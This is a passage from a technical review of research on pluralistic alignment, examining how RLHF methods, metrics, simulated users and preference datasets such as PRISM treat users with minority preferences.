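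They score this conditional version by the KL divergence between the policy's relative preference for two answers and the reward model's. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. On Llama, the average answer also grew from 108 to 254 tokens. With a lower threshold, the average was 256 tokens at every setting of β. That looks like the generation limit, so the models may have kept generating until they reached it.

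The score also doesn't measure the amplification that a small β causes. Xiao and colleagues treat r/β as the reward in their experiments, so in the β = 0.1 example a policy that gives A 98 per cent of the time would count as a perfect match. The Llama figures above come from β = 1, where the problem doesn't arise. With β = 0.1 the improvement was smaller, from 1.53 to 1.33.

A perfect preference-matching policy restores the minority's answer to the output but doesn't direct it to the people who want it, because it only matches the population's frequencies.

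### Personalised models that ignore the user

A personalised method can fall back to average preferences while still appearing to use information about the user. In variational preference learning, for example, training penalises the model when the distribution of the hidden user variable z differs from a fixed default. If the reward model can predict most choices without z, keeping that distribution near the default for every user may give the lowest training loss.

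Machine-learning researchers call this "posterior collapse", and *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) documents it in variational preference learning. The diagnostic experiment reverses every choice in a user's history to create an imaginary user with opposite tastes, then compares the two users' encodings. The encodings settled clearly apart in a working model but were almost identical in a collapsed one. Posterior collapse would explain why variational preference learning's scores matched the ordinary reward model's for all eight users in Dong and colleagues' PersonalLLM results.

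The same idea works for any personalised method. An experimenter runs the system twice on the same prompts, once with a user's own identifier or history and once with somebody else's, and checks whether the outputs change. The experimenter can also shuffle identities across the whole test set and measure how far accuracy falls. If nothing changes, the system is not using the information about the user.

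A small change is harder to interpret, because many pairs of users agree. In a population split 80–20, two people chosen at random belong to the same group 68 per cent of the time, so even a perfect personalised model would change its answer in only 32 per cent of random swaps. The experimenter can calculate this expected rate from people's recorded choices, or swap only users who disagree on the prompt. Reversing a user's choices gives a stronger contrast but may create an unrealistic user who prefers rude answers to polite ones and wrong answers to right ones. A model could respond strongly to that user and still fail to tell two real users apart.

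### Loss of variety in wording

A model's output can become repetitive for reasons unrelated to who its users are. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists of four driving-related responses, ranked by the severity of their physical consequences. On 600 new lists, the trained model put the right response first 99.5 per cent of the time, but almost every text it produced degenerated into repetitions of one meaningless token, "textt". Fourteen of the 17 base models in the study collapsed in a similar way, repeating one token or several forms of one word.

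A shift in the models' internal states caused the collapse by lowering the scores of good and bad responses together. In four collapsing runs, it cut both scores by 15 to 65 nats per token (a nat is a unit of log-probability) but changed the gap between them by at most 2.7. The training loss depends on the gap, so training did little to limit the shift. Direct preference optimisation at its usual settings also produced a shared shift, but it did not disrupt generation.

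The driving lists had one ranking rule and no disagreement between users, so the models had no minority to neglect. An experimenter who measured only output diversity would still have recorded a large collapse. The same measurement can also miss a real collapse, as when a model recommends coffee in a thousand different ways but never recommends tea. To test for consensus collapse, experimenters need to group answers by the difference that users care about before they measure variety.

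Li and colleagues' result is also a reason to be cautious about relying on reward-model accuracy. Across 17 runs on a general dataset, the better a run ranked unseen answers, the less often two public reward models preferred its generated text to the base model's.

### Distance from people's answers

For a policy that answers everyone alike, identity swaps are useless, and the natural test is to compare its answer frequencies with those of people. Total variation distance is a common measure:

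TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

The sum runs over all possible answers. The result is the share of probability that would have to move between answers to make the two distributions equal, so 0 means they are identical and 1 means they don't overlap. If people split 60–40 and the policy splits 98–2, the distance is 0.38.

A model can have a distance of zero for the whole population and still have large errors for the groups in it. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, when the model swaps the answers of the 80 per cent and 20 per cent groups, the aggregate distance is 0 but each group's distance is 0.6.

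Another useful measure is the spread between users, meaning the average distance between the answers a personalised system gives to different users on the same prompt. Suppose a model gives those two groups 70 and 30 per cent yes before training, and 55 and 45 per cent afterwards. The spread has fallen from 0.4 to 0.1, which suggests collapse, while the aggregate distance has stayed at 0. It is better to compare the model's spread with people's own, here 0.6, because a model may also exaggerate differences. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) makes this comparison between countries for simulated survey respondents and finds that the prompting method that most often had the best matching scores also flattened differences most.

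Spread alone would not reveal the error in the model with the swapped groups. Its two groups differ by 0.6, the same as in people, and its answers change a lot under an identity swap. Only the distance within each group shows that the answers go to the wrong people.

The same problem arises when a model overreacts to information about the user. Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring how far the model's answers are from a group's real answers, with and without the information. If a group splits 70–30, a model that gives 50–50 by default is 0.2 away. The model may move to 95–5 when told about the group. That is a large change in the right direction, but the distance is now 0.25, so the information has made the model less accurate. They also suggest including questions on which groups hardly differ, since a faithful model should leave those answers largely unchanged.

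### Answers that lose all their probability

The total variation distance between a group's answers and a model's can be small even when the model drops one answer entirely. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, members of a group choose three answers in proportions of 70, 20 and 10 per cent, and a model gives 70, 30 and 0. The distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose. A model that gave 60, 30 and 10 would have the same distance and keep all three answers.

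Experimenters should therefore check whether the model still gives some probability to each answer with real support. If it gives any of them zero, the KL divergence from people's distribution to the model's is infinite. In the other direction, the divergence is about 0.12, which doesn't reveal that an answer has been lost.

An answer can be missing from a limited number of samples by chance. If a model gives an answer 10 per cent of the time, 20 samples will miss it about 12 per cent of the time, and 50 samples will miss it only 0.5 per cent of the time. If the model gives it 1 per cent of the time, 50 samples will miss it more often than not. The human data have the same weakness, since a random sample of 30 respondents has about a one-in-five chance of missing a view held by 5 per cent of people. Views that were not among the answer options are missing from both sides of the comparison.

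How an answer is obtained from the model also affects the result. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating the probability of the first token, the frequency in sampled answers and the percentages in a model's description of itself as interchangeable. Decoding settings can also hide a split that training has preserved. If a policy gives answer A a 60 per cent probability and the software always selects the most probable answer, users will see A every time.

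### Several acceptable answers, one winner

A comparison forces people to choose, so it cannot record that someone would have been content with either answer. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this missing information in *Hidden Consensus*, using questions on which Malaysians might reasonably differ. They give the example of the country's independence date. Malaya became independent in 1957, but it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963.

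The researchers drew topics from Malaysian online discussions and had three language models answer each of 107 prompts. They randomly assigned each prompt to three of the 20 participants, who marked each answer as acceptable or not and gave short reasons. Participants could accept as many answers as they liked. An answer had majority support if at least two of its three raters accepted it.

On 85 of the 107 prompts (79 per cent), at least two answers had majority support. On these prompts, a procedure that keeps only the most accepted answer would discard at least one other that a two-thirds majority accepted. The third answer in each set, labelled C, won on only 14 prompts but had majority support on 73. On a prompt about the use of Malay in a private company, all three raters accepted a practical answer about office norms. Two also accepted an answer about the tension between those norms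 and national identity, but single-winner selection would drop that answer.

Participants marked 625 of 963 answers acceptable, or 65 per cent, which makes the 79 per cent figure less striking. If each answer had independently had a 65 per cent chance of being accepted in every rating, about 80 per cent of prompts would have had two or more majority-supported answers. The figure therefore mainly reflects how often participants accepted answers. It is not evidence that different cultural groups supported different answers, and the participants' written reasons are more relevant to that question. The apparent dominance of answer A, which won 57 prompts, is also doubtful, because a tie-breaking rule chose the winner on the 44 prompts with no sole leader, and B had more acceptances overall.

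The discarded answers also had majority support, so the study isn't direct evidence about minorities, but it does affect how to interpret experiments on them. If 40 per cent of users prefer B, always giving A may harm them a great deal or hardly at all, depending on whether they find A acceptable. Experimenters can't distinguish these cases if they record only choices, so it would help to also ask users which answers they find acceptable.

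### Pairwise calibration

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping several reward models instead of one. Its criterion, pairwise calibration, requires that for every prompt and pair of answers A and B, the share of reward models that score A above B equals the share of people who prefer A. If 60 per cent of people prefer A, three out of five equally weighted reward models should score A higher. The calibration error is the squared difference between the two shares, averaged over pairs.

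A single reward model must rank one answer above the other, so its share is always 1 or 0, and its smallest error on this pair is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. The model could still predict a probability of exactly 0.6, but the criterion uses only rankings, because they largely determine what a trained policy does. Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set of reward models is enough, and that the number needed for an error of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε. They build the set one model at a time, training each new model on the remaining error. In their experiments, such sets had a lower error than the best possible single ranking.

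The method needs only the share of annotators who chose each answer, not information about who they are. But these shares are noisy when few people judge each pair. With three raters and a true 60–40 split, random variation alone adds an average of 0.08 to the measured error of a perfectly calibrated set, half the error of the best single model.

Without knowing who gave each answer, calibration also cannot show whether the same people disagree with the majority on different prompts. If two prompts each split people 60–40, the same 40 per cent might dissent both times, or two separate groups of 40 per cent might each dissent once. A set of reward models that fits the first population is also perfectly calibrated for the second, although nobody in the second dissents on both prompts. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and don't claim to recover the real groups.

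Their treatment of outliers creates a more serious problem for minority users. A calibrated set might include a reward model that encodes extreme views, so they define a disagreement score, the probability that a reward model and a randomly chosen person rank a random pair differently. They prove that a developer can remove high-scoring models with only a limited increase in calibration error. Now suppose the same 20 per cent of people disagree with the other 80 per cent on every pair. The majority's reward model scores 0.2 and the minority's scores 0.8. If the developer removes models that score more than three times the best possible value, the minority's model is removed. The calibration error is then only 0.2² = 0.04, although a fifth of the population is no longer represented.

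A calibrated set of policies can serve an individual user if the system picks the policy that best fits that user's stated preference. If the system instead samples a policy at random for each request, it only matches how common each preference is in the population.

### When convergence is the right result

If 95 per cent of people prefer the same answer, a policy that nearly always gives it may be working well. Wu and Bodhwani make this point about distributions in general, and add that a model amplifies stereotypes if it invents differences between groups that agree. A model also shouldn't give 10 per cent of users a wrong drug dose just because 10 per cent of annotators preferred it. Xiao and colleagues require preference matching only for prompts with no single correct answer.

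Some tasks need one shared answer even though people disagree, such as the wording of a public notice or a rule for an online forum. Online deliberation platforms look for ideas that most of a community can agree on. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (Blair, Armstrong and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a search for the region of opinion with the highest expected agreement, giving more weight to topics that come up more often. Convergence is the aim in such tasks, and the Borda rule's tendency to favour broadly acceptable answers may be an advantage. The shared answer still disadvantages the minority, so it is reasonable to ask how acceptable it is to them.

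Convergence is a failure when users have stable and different preferences, they could safely receive different answers, and the system has enough information to tell them apart. Without that information, giving everyone the majority's answer may be the best the system can do, and the remedy is to collect more information about users.

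## Experiments with users whose preferences are set by the experimenter

A constructed user is a simulated user whose preferences the experimenter sets with a rule, a reward model or a direct instruction. Researchers have to infer real people's preferences from a limited record of choices. With a constructed user, the experimenter already knows the preferences and can apply them to any new text, including answers that a policy generates after training. The experimenter can also cut a minority's share of the data from 20 per cent to 1 per cent without changing what its members want.

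The experimenter knows the true preferences, so they can also calculate the best achievable result. Suppose two groups always want opposite answers, and a single policy gives both groups answer A with probability p. One group gets its preferred answer with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, so the worse-off group's probability is at most 0.5. A method that reaches 0.48 for that group is close to the best a single policy can do, though 0.48 would look poor to a reader who didn't know the limit.

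### How experimenters build users

The simplest constructed user follows a measurable rule. One user prefers whichever film review a sentiment classifier rates as more positive, and another prefers whichever review is shorter. Researchers can use a rule to label any number of comparisons with little effort, and anyone can check the labels. A rule can also combine qualities, for example by weighting sentiment at 70 per cent and brevity at 30 per cent.

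PersonalLLM uses existing reward models instead. Each simulated user prefers the answer that its reward model scores higher. Dong and colleagues explain that blending the models' scores creates more users. Suppose one model scores answer A 2 points above answer B, and another scores B 1 point above A. A user who puts weight w on the first model and 1 − w on the second prefers A if 2w is greater than 1 − w, or w is above one third. An experimenter can vary the weights to produce many users with related but different tastes.

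These users respond to the whole text, not just to one named quality, but it is hard to tell what preferences each one represents. Developers usually train reward models to predict preferences that many people share, so a model that often disagrees with the others may represent unusual preferences or may just be a poor predictor. This doubt applies to user 8, the only dissenting user in Dong and colleagues' experiments.

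In P-SOUPS, a language model chooses between answers according to a preference described in its instructions. The preferences come in three opposed pairs: answers a young schoolchild could follow or only a PhD student in the field could, concise or very informative answers, and friendly or unfriendly ones. Taking one preference from each pair gives eight possible users, but Dong and colleagues' statistics list six, perhaps one for each individual preference.

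A model also writes the P-SOUPS answers, following instructions that combine the same preferences in different ways. The two answers in a comparison therefore differ in exactly the ways that users disagree about, so nearly every comparison divides the users. Dong and colleagues call this an artefact of the design and warn that results on P-SOUPS may not carry over to real applications.

### Film reviews and the max-min objective

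Chakraborty and colleagues tested MaxMin-RLHF in two experiments that later researchers have built on. The first used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and film reviews from IMDb. In 80 per cent of the preference data, the simulated rater chose the more positive review, as judged by a sentiment classifier. In the other 20 per cent, the rater chose the shorter one. When the researchers ran ordinary RLHF on the combined data, the model learned to write very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted.

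Averaging does not fully explain this result. Suppose length and sentiment are unrelated. If two reviews are about equally positive, the majority is equally likely to choose either, while the minority always picks the shorter, so the shorter review wins 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 60 per cent of the time. If two reviews are equally long, the more positive one wins 90 per cent of the time by the same reasoning. An accurate pooled reward model would therefore still reward brevity, but less strongly than positive sentiment. The result may arise because longer reviews have room for more praise, so a policy that increases positive sentiment also increases length.

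MaxMin-RLHF instead looks for the policy that maximises

lowest average reward of any group − β × KL(policy, reference model)

Training uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Each update favours whichever group currently has the lowest average, so the favoured group can change during training. In the film experiment, the resulting policy wrote reviews that were both positive and short.

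This was an easy test, because the groups' preferences do not conflict. The majority does not care about length and the minority does not care about sentiment, so a short positive review satisfies both. The experiment is evidence that ordinary RLHF can neglect a minority even when it could serve them without making the majority worse off. It does not show what max-min training would do for two groups that want opposite things.

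### GPT-4 as rater and judge

The second experiment did use opposed preferences. The policy was Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-4 simulated the raters by following the P-SOUPS instructions. Each experiment combined two opposed groups of 40 simulated users each, with 30 from each group for training and 10 for testing.

MaxMin-RLHF first had to work out which group each user belonged to by matching each user to one of two reward models. It considers all of a user's choices together, so weak evidence from each choice adds up quickly. If one model gives each of a user's ten choices a probability of 0.6 and the other gives each 0.4, the full set is (0.6/0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 58 times more likely under the first. After four rounds of assigning users and refitting the models, the algorithm had placed every user in the correct group.

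That success depended on favourable conditions. The two groups were the same size, the researchers told the algorithm how many groups to find, and all the users in a group apparently followed the same instruction. A real population may have no clear number of groups, and many people would fit more than one.

Chakraborty and colleagues also varied the group sizes to see how this affected an ordinary single reward model. The majority wanted simple answers and the minority wanted expert ones.

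| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 |

Minority accuracy fell by 22 points between 1:1 and 2:1, even though the minority still made up a third of users at 2:1, and by only 7 more points as the ratio rose further. At 10:1, the model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than random guessing would. All eight accuracies are multiples of 0.004, which is consistent with 250 test comparisons per group. With so few comparisons, the first drop is convincing, but the later, smaller ones are less certain.

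The table also shows that between 1:1 and 10:1, the majority gained 5 points of accuracy while the minority lost 28, and accuracy with equal weight on the two groups fell from 0.686 to 0.568. If both groups judge the same kinds of pairs, a single model can gain accuracy for the majority on a disputed pair only by losing it for the minority, so the gain and loss should roughly match. Something besides this trade-off must therefore have lowered accuracy. The skewed datasets may have been smaller, or the two groups' test pairs may have differed in difficulty.

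The researchers then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. For each comparison, GPT-4 took the role of a member of one of the groups. Each cell gives the percentage win rates for the two groups in the column heading. The second group is the minority in the 2:1, 6:1 and 10:1 rows.

| Training | Simple / expert | Concise / informative | Friendly / unfriendly |
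|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| Single reward model, 1:1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Single reward model, 2:1 | 57.8 / 44.0 | 55.6 / 51.7 | 55.6 / 48.9 |
| Single reward model, 6:1 | 54.8 / 48.0 | 52.1 / 49.4 | 58.1 / 46.7 |
| Single reward model, 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF raised the second group's win rate by 10 to 15 points compared with the 10:1 policies. But the table has only one row for MaxMin-RLHF, which seems to come from training on equal groups. If so, the fair comparison is with the 1:1 row, where MaxMin-RLHF's advantage for the second group is 2, 3 and 8 points. Differences of that size are hard to distinguish from noise with 50 prompts. The experiment doesn't show how MaxMin-RLHF performs when the minority is small.

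One policy also beat the original model for both of two opposed groups, which is surprising. If the two judges disagreed about every pair of answers, the policy's two win rates would add up to 100. For simple and expert answers, they add up to 117.5. Unless the researchers also gave the policy each group's instruction, both judges must often have preferred the same answer. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from qualities that both groups liked, such as better writing or greater completeness.

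### When the minority is small

Mukherjee and colleagues tested MaxMin-RLHF with small minorities and compared it with an oracle, a policy trained with the same max-min objective but on the true preferences instead of learned reward models. Any shortfall against the oracle therefore mainly reflects errors in learning what the groups want. When they repeated the film-review experiment, MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority share of about 20 per cent to approach parity, and at smaller shares the minority's score was well below the oracle's.

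The figure of 20 per cent is unlikely to hold in general. MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate reward model to each group, so the number of comparisons from a group should matter more than its share of the dataset. A 20 per cent group in a dataset of 1,000 comparisons supplies 200 of them, while a 1 per cent group in a dataset of 100,000 supplies 1,000. Share and number fall together in a dataset of fixed size, but an experimenter could separate their effects by keeping the minority's comparisons fixed and adding more from the majority.

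SharedRep-RLHF, the method that Mukherjee and colleagues propose, keeps the max-min objective but changes how the reward models learn. The reward for group u is

r(u) = φ · B w(u)

Here φ is an embedding, a list of numbers with which a language model represents the prompt and answer. The matrix B converts the embedding into K features that all groups share, and w(u) holds the group's weights on those features. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. MaxMin-RLHF instead has to learn a weight for every number in the embedding (768 for GPT-2) from one group's comparisons alone. If B already has a feature for brevity, learned from the majority's data, the minority's few comparisons are needed only to estimate how much the minority cares about brevity.

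The researchers also give a mathematical argument, based on bounds on the estimation error for each group. For MaxMin-RLHF, the bound is proportional to 1/√N(u), where N(u) is the number of comparisons from that group. For SharedRep-RLHF, it is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons from all groups. Leaving constants aside, this makes the bound ten times smaller for a group that supplies 1 per cent of the data. But the SharedRep-RLHF bound does not depend on how many comparisons the group itself supplies. It would imply an accurate reward model even for a group that supplied none, although the data could not then determine that group's weights. The real advantage must therefore be smaller than the bounds imply.

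This explanation has another problem. All the experiments have two groups, and most set K to 2. The shared matrix can then hold one column for each group, which amounts to two separate reward models, so the formula doesn't force the groups to share anything. Any benefit from sharing must come from how training proceeds. For example, the majority's comparisons may shape the shared layer first and give the minority's weights useful features to start from.

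Mukherjee and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks:

| Task | Policy model | Majority's preference | Minority's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | GPT-2 | Brevity | 70% positive sentiment, 30% brevity |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 80% brevity, 20% correctness | 80% step-by-step "Socratic" explanation, 20% correctness |
| Dialogue (Anthropic-HH) | TinyLlama 1.1B | 70% harmlessness, 30% helpfulness | Helpfulness |

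In every task the two groups have one quality in common, which SharedRep-RLHF is meant to exploit. The film-review groups differ from those in Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment, where the majority cared only about sentiment and the minority only about length. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the method serves a minority that has nothing in common with the majority.

These are the minority's average scores on the first two tasks:

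| Minority share | Film reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Film reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Maths, MaxMin-RLHF | Maths, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| Oracle | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

On film reviews, SharedRep-RLHF did better than MaxMin-RLHF at every minority share. It closed about 44 per cent of the gap between MaxMin-RLHF and the oracle with a 1 per cent minority, and about 39 per cent with a 20 per cent minority. The majority's average score also rose. At the 1 per cent share it was 0.693, compared with 0.445 for MaxMin-RLHF and 0.848 for the oracle. MaxMin-RLHF's score is strikingly low for a group that supplied 99 per cent of the data, probably because a max-min method can spend much of its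 training pursuing a poor estimate of the minority's preferences, which helps neither group.

Win rates against the oracle were less favourable. A policy as good as the oracle would win about half the time if ties were rare, but SharedRep-RLHF won only 25 to 32 per cent of comparisons for the minority, and MaxMin-RLHF 21 to 28 per cent. For the majority, average scores and win rates sometimes favoured different methods. At the 10 per cent share, SharedRep-RLHF had a higher average score than MaxMin-RLHF (0.767 against 0.592) but a lower win rate (32 per cent against 40). This can happen because a win rate counts only which answer is better, while an average score also depends on how much better it is.

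The maths results are mixed. At a minority share of 5 per cent, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's win rate from 5 to 25 per cent, the largest gain in the study. At 15 and 20 per cent, MaxMin-RLHF had both the higher score and the higher win rate. Mukherjee and colleagues say that this came at the majority's expense. That is true at 20 per cent, where the majority scored 0.522 under MaxMin-RLHF and 0.599 under SharedRep-RLHF, but at 15 per cent the majority did slightly better under MaxMin-RLHF too.

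The order of the maths scores is also odd. MaxMin-RLHF did better with a 1 per cent minority than with a 5 or 10 per cent one, and SharedRep-RLHF got slightly worse as the minority supplied more data. Chance differences between training runs could explain both patterns, and the reported margins of error of 0.002 to 0.004 are probably too small to include such differences.

In the dialogue task, the majority was the worst-off group under both methods. With a 1 per cent minority, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017, close to the oracle's 0.032, but lowered the majority's score from −0.119 to −0.329, far below the oracle's 0.442. Max-min training aims to raise the lowest score, so SharedRep-RLHF did worse by its own objective even though the minority's score improved.

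### Control tasks

Researchers also use constructed users in simulated control tasks, where they can check directly whether a policy does what a user wants. Chakraborty and colleagues illustrated their method with a delivery vehicle that had to serve two groups on a grid. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, reported results for each user in driving, reaching, walking and kitchen tasks.

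Their method does not require a record of who made each comparison. It represents every recorded stretch of behaviour as a list of numbers and subtracts the rejected behaviour from the preferred one. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, then finds a few directions along which these differences vary most. A new user judges some pairs of behaviours, and the method gives more weight to the directions that best explain those choices. The weighted combination becomes that user's reward. A second version also uses raters' identities when it learns the representations.

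In the reaching task, a robot arm can move to any of four goals, and each of four users wants a different one. The table gives the percentage of held-out choices that each model predicted correctly, averaged over five training runs. The personalised methods adapted to each user using 60 comparisons from that user.

| Method | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
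| Single reward model | 44.0 | 65.3 | 24.0 | 85.3 | 54.7 |
| Variational preference learning | 27.3 | 71.3 | 52.7 | 56.7 | 52.0 |
| New method, anonymous | 87.3 | 92.7 | 99.3 | 94.7 | 93.5 |
| New method, with identities | 96.0 | 93.3 | 87.3 | 95.3 | 93.0 |

The single reward model predicted user 4's choices well but got most of user 3's wrong, even though each goal had only one user and so neither was in the minority. Its average of 54.7 per cent hides this difference and, taken alone, would suggest that the model learned almost nothing. The new method correctly predicted at least 87 per cent of each user's choices.

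A kitchen task shows even more clearly how an average can hide differences between users. One user wanted the robot to open a microwave and the other wanted it to move a kettle. Variational preference learning averaged 50.4 per cent, with little variation between training runs, but each user's own score had a standard deviation of about 39 points. In most runs, the model seems to have learned the preference of one user at random and applied it to both.

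Better predictions did not always lead to better behaviour. In the driving task, user 3 wanted above all to avoid collisions. The anonymous method predicted 73 per cent of this user's choices, compared with 65 per cent for the single reward model. But its policy scored −20.5 for user 3, where zero means no collisions, while the single reward model's policy scored −6.3. The version with identities predicted 84 per cent of the choices and still scored −11.0. The average over the three users rose under both versions of the new method because the users who wanted speed and the right-hand lane gained.

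Kalra and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too little variety of behaviour for user 3. This user's reward also changes only when a collision happens, which gives the learning algorithm little information to learn from. A similar problem arose in a kitchen task with four goals, where the anonymous method predicted 72 per cent of choices correctly but its policies completed the user's preferred task only 5 per cent of the time. With identities, the figures were 78 and 66 per cent.

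With constructed users, an experimenter can also leave a preference out of the training data completely and then introduce a user who has it. Kalra and colleagues did this in the reaching task by training on some of the goals and testing on another. After 30 comparisons from the new user, the anonymous method predicted 94 per cent of that user's choices and variational preference learning predicted 42 per cent. Their behaviour differed much less, with rewards of 22.7 and 19.6 respectively.

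### What constructed users leave out

A failure with constructed users is strong evidence against a method. If the method neglects a group whose members all want one simple thing and never change their minds, it is unlikely to do better with real people. Success is weaker evidence, because the design removes several difficulties that real people present.

The first is inconsistency. Mukherjee and colleagues' simulated raters always choose the answer with the higher true score, but people sometimes reverse their choices. If a tenth of choices were randomly reversed, it would take roughly 1.6 times as many comparisons to measure a weak preference equally well. That loss of precision would matter little for a group with 10,000 comparisons but might matter a lot for a group with 100, so noise is likely to hurt small groups most.

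Perfect consistency also removes information about how strongly people feel. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, near-unanimous choices imply a large difference in reward and wavering choices imply a small one. If a user never wavers, a larger difference always fits the choices better, so the size of the learned rewards depends partly on when training stops. Max-min training compares the size of different groups' rewards, so this could affect which group it treats as the worst off.

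Most of these experiments also divide people into a few distinct groups. Mukherjee and colleagues use only two groups in each population and assume that the developer knows which one each rater belongs to. A method can pass such a test and still be unable to help someone whose tastes lie between two groups or resemble nobody else's. Simulated users who combine several reward models, as in PersonalLLM, are more realistic in this respect, unless nearly all the weight is on one model.

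The preferences usually concern named qualities and stay the same for every prompt. A simulated user who likes brevity wants every answer to be short, but a real person may want a short answer about a train time and a long one about a medical diagnosis. A method that learned one overall preference for length would serve that person badly. Preferences about named qualities are also easier to learn, because language models already represent features such as length and sentiment.

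The same model often supplies both the training labels and the final judgement, as GPT-4 did in Chakraborty and colleagues' second experiment. If GPT-4 labels joke-filled answers as friendly, the policy learns to tell jokes and then receives a high score for friendliness, whether or not a person would find the answers friendly. Using a classifier or reward model in both roles creates the same risk, because the policy can learn to exploit its mistakes. Experimenters can reduce the problem by using a different model for the final judgement or, better, by asking people who hold the preference.

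## Benchmarks built from the recorded preferences of real people

Using real people's choices avoids the question of whether simulated users resemble real ones. But a dataset can show how a method treats users with minority preferences only if its builders recorded the necessary information.

A benchmark needs a stable identifier for each rater so that an experimenter can group one person's choices and score a method on that person alone. Each person must also make enough choices for the experimenter to adapt the method on some and test it on others. Several people should judge the same answers to the same prompt, since a comparison that only one person saw has no majority or minority. Finally, the answers must include ones that people with minority preferences want. Someone who wants a religious answer but sees four secular ones will still pick one, and the dataset will record a preference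 for it.

Two datasets come closest to meeting these requirements. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recorded how people around the world rated answers in their own conversations with language models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* presents Community Alignment, a larger dataset from Meta, and compares both datasets with Anthropic's older HH dialogues.

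Other benchmarks record the opinions of groups. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduces OpinionQA, which is built from American opinion polls. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) introduces GlobalOpinionQA, a similar benchmark for countries. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) uses votes on Reddit.

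| Dataset | Stable rater identifiers | Choices per person | People judging the same prompt | Answers that minorities would choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | No | Unknown | 1 | Weak: ordinary model answers |
| PRISM | Yes | Median of 19 | 1 | Weak: 21 models with similar defaults |
| Community Alignment | Yes | Median of 67 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Better for values, untested for other differences |
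| OpinionQA | In the polls, but the benchmark scores group totals | About 100 questions in a typical poll | Typically thousands | Fixed options written by survey experts |
| GlobalOpinionQA | No, national totals only | None recorded | National survey samples | Fixed survey options |
| CommunityBench | No, votes are anonymous | Unknown | Varies with the number of voters | Comments by Reddit users |

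### PRISM

Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants, born in 75 countries, through the research platform Prolific in late 2023. Each participant first completed a survey about their background and what they wanted from a language model. They were then asked to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something people around them disagree on.

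The participant wrote the opening prompt, and up to four of 21 models answered it. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded the position as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two answers in each later turn, and the participant rated both. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored answers, each linked to its rater's identifier and profile.

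Because participants chose their own subjects, PRISM contains many prompts whose answers people care about. But each prompt has only one rater, so an experimenter can't compute anyone's majority-vote accuracy directly from PRISM and has to define minorities some other way, for example by demographic profile or by clustering.

PRISM also has few choices per person. The median participant made 19 comparisons, counting each round of ratings as one. If a method predicted about half of that person's choices correctly, the 95 per cent margin of error on its accuracy would be about 22 percentage points either way, even if the experimenter used all 19 comparisons for testing and none for adapting the method. With Community Alignment's median of 67, the margin would be about 12 points. PRISM therefore supports claims about averages over many people much better than claims about one person.

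About 70 per cent of PRISM's rating rounds come from later turns, in which both answers are from the same model. Kirk and colleagues found that these answers were more alike in style and content and received closer scores. They also told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, so that length wouldn't dominate the ratings and participants wouldn't tire. That was reasonable for a study of values, but people who like long, detailed answers couldn't show that preference.

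Kirk and colleagues recruited samples in the United Kingdom and the United States to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity, but still found some skew. They ran separate studies in 33 other countries and set quotas so that each world region had a similar number of participants. The full sample still leans towards white, Western and educated people.

PRISM's scores also need care because people use the slider differently. One person may give good answers 90 and bad ones 70, while another gives 60 and 10. If an experimenter averages raw scores, a group of generous raters will look better served than a group of strict ones who like the same answers. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, estimated a separate line for each of 1,394 participants to convert a reward model's output into that person's scores:

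predicted score = slope × reward + offset

A line fitted to one person's few ratings can reflect chance variation, so Raj moved each person's slope and offset towards the population's, moving them further when that person's estimates were less certain. The typical error in predicting new scores was 25.5 points with one line for everybody, 23.7 with separate unadjusted lines, and 23.3 with the adjusted lines.

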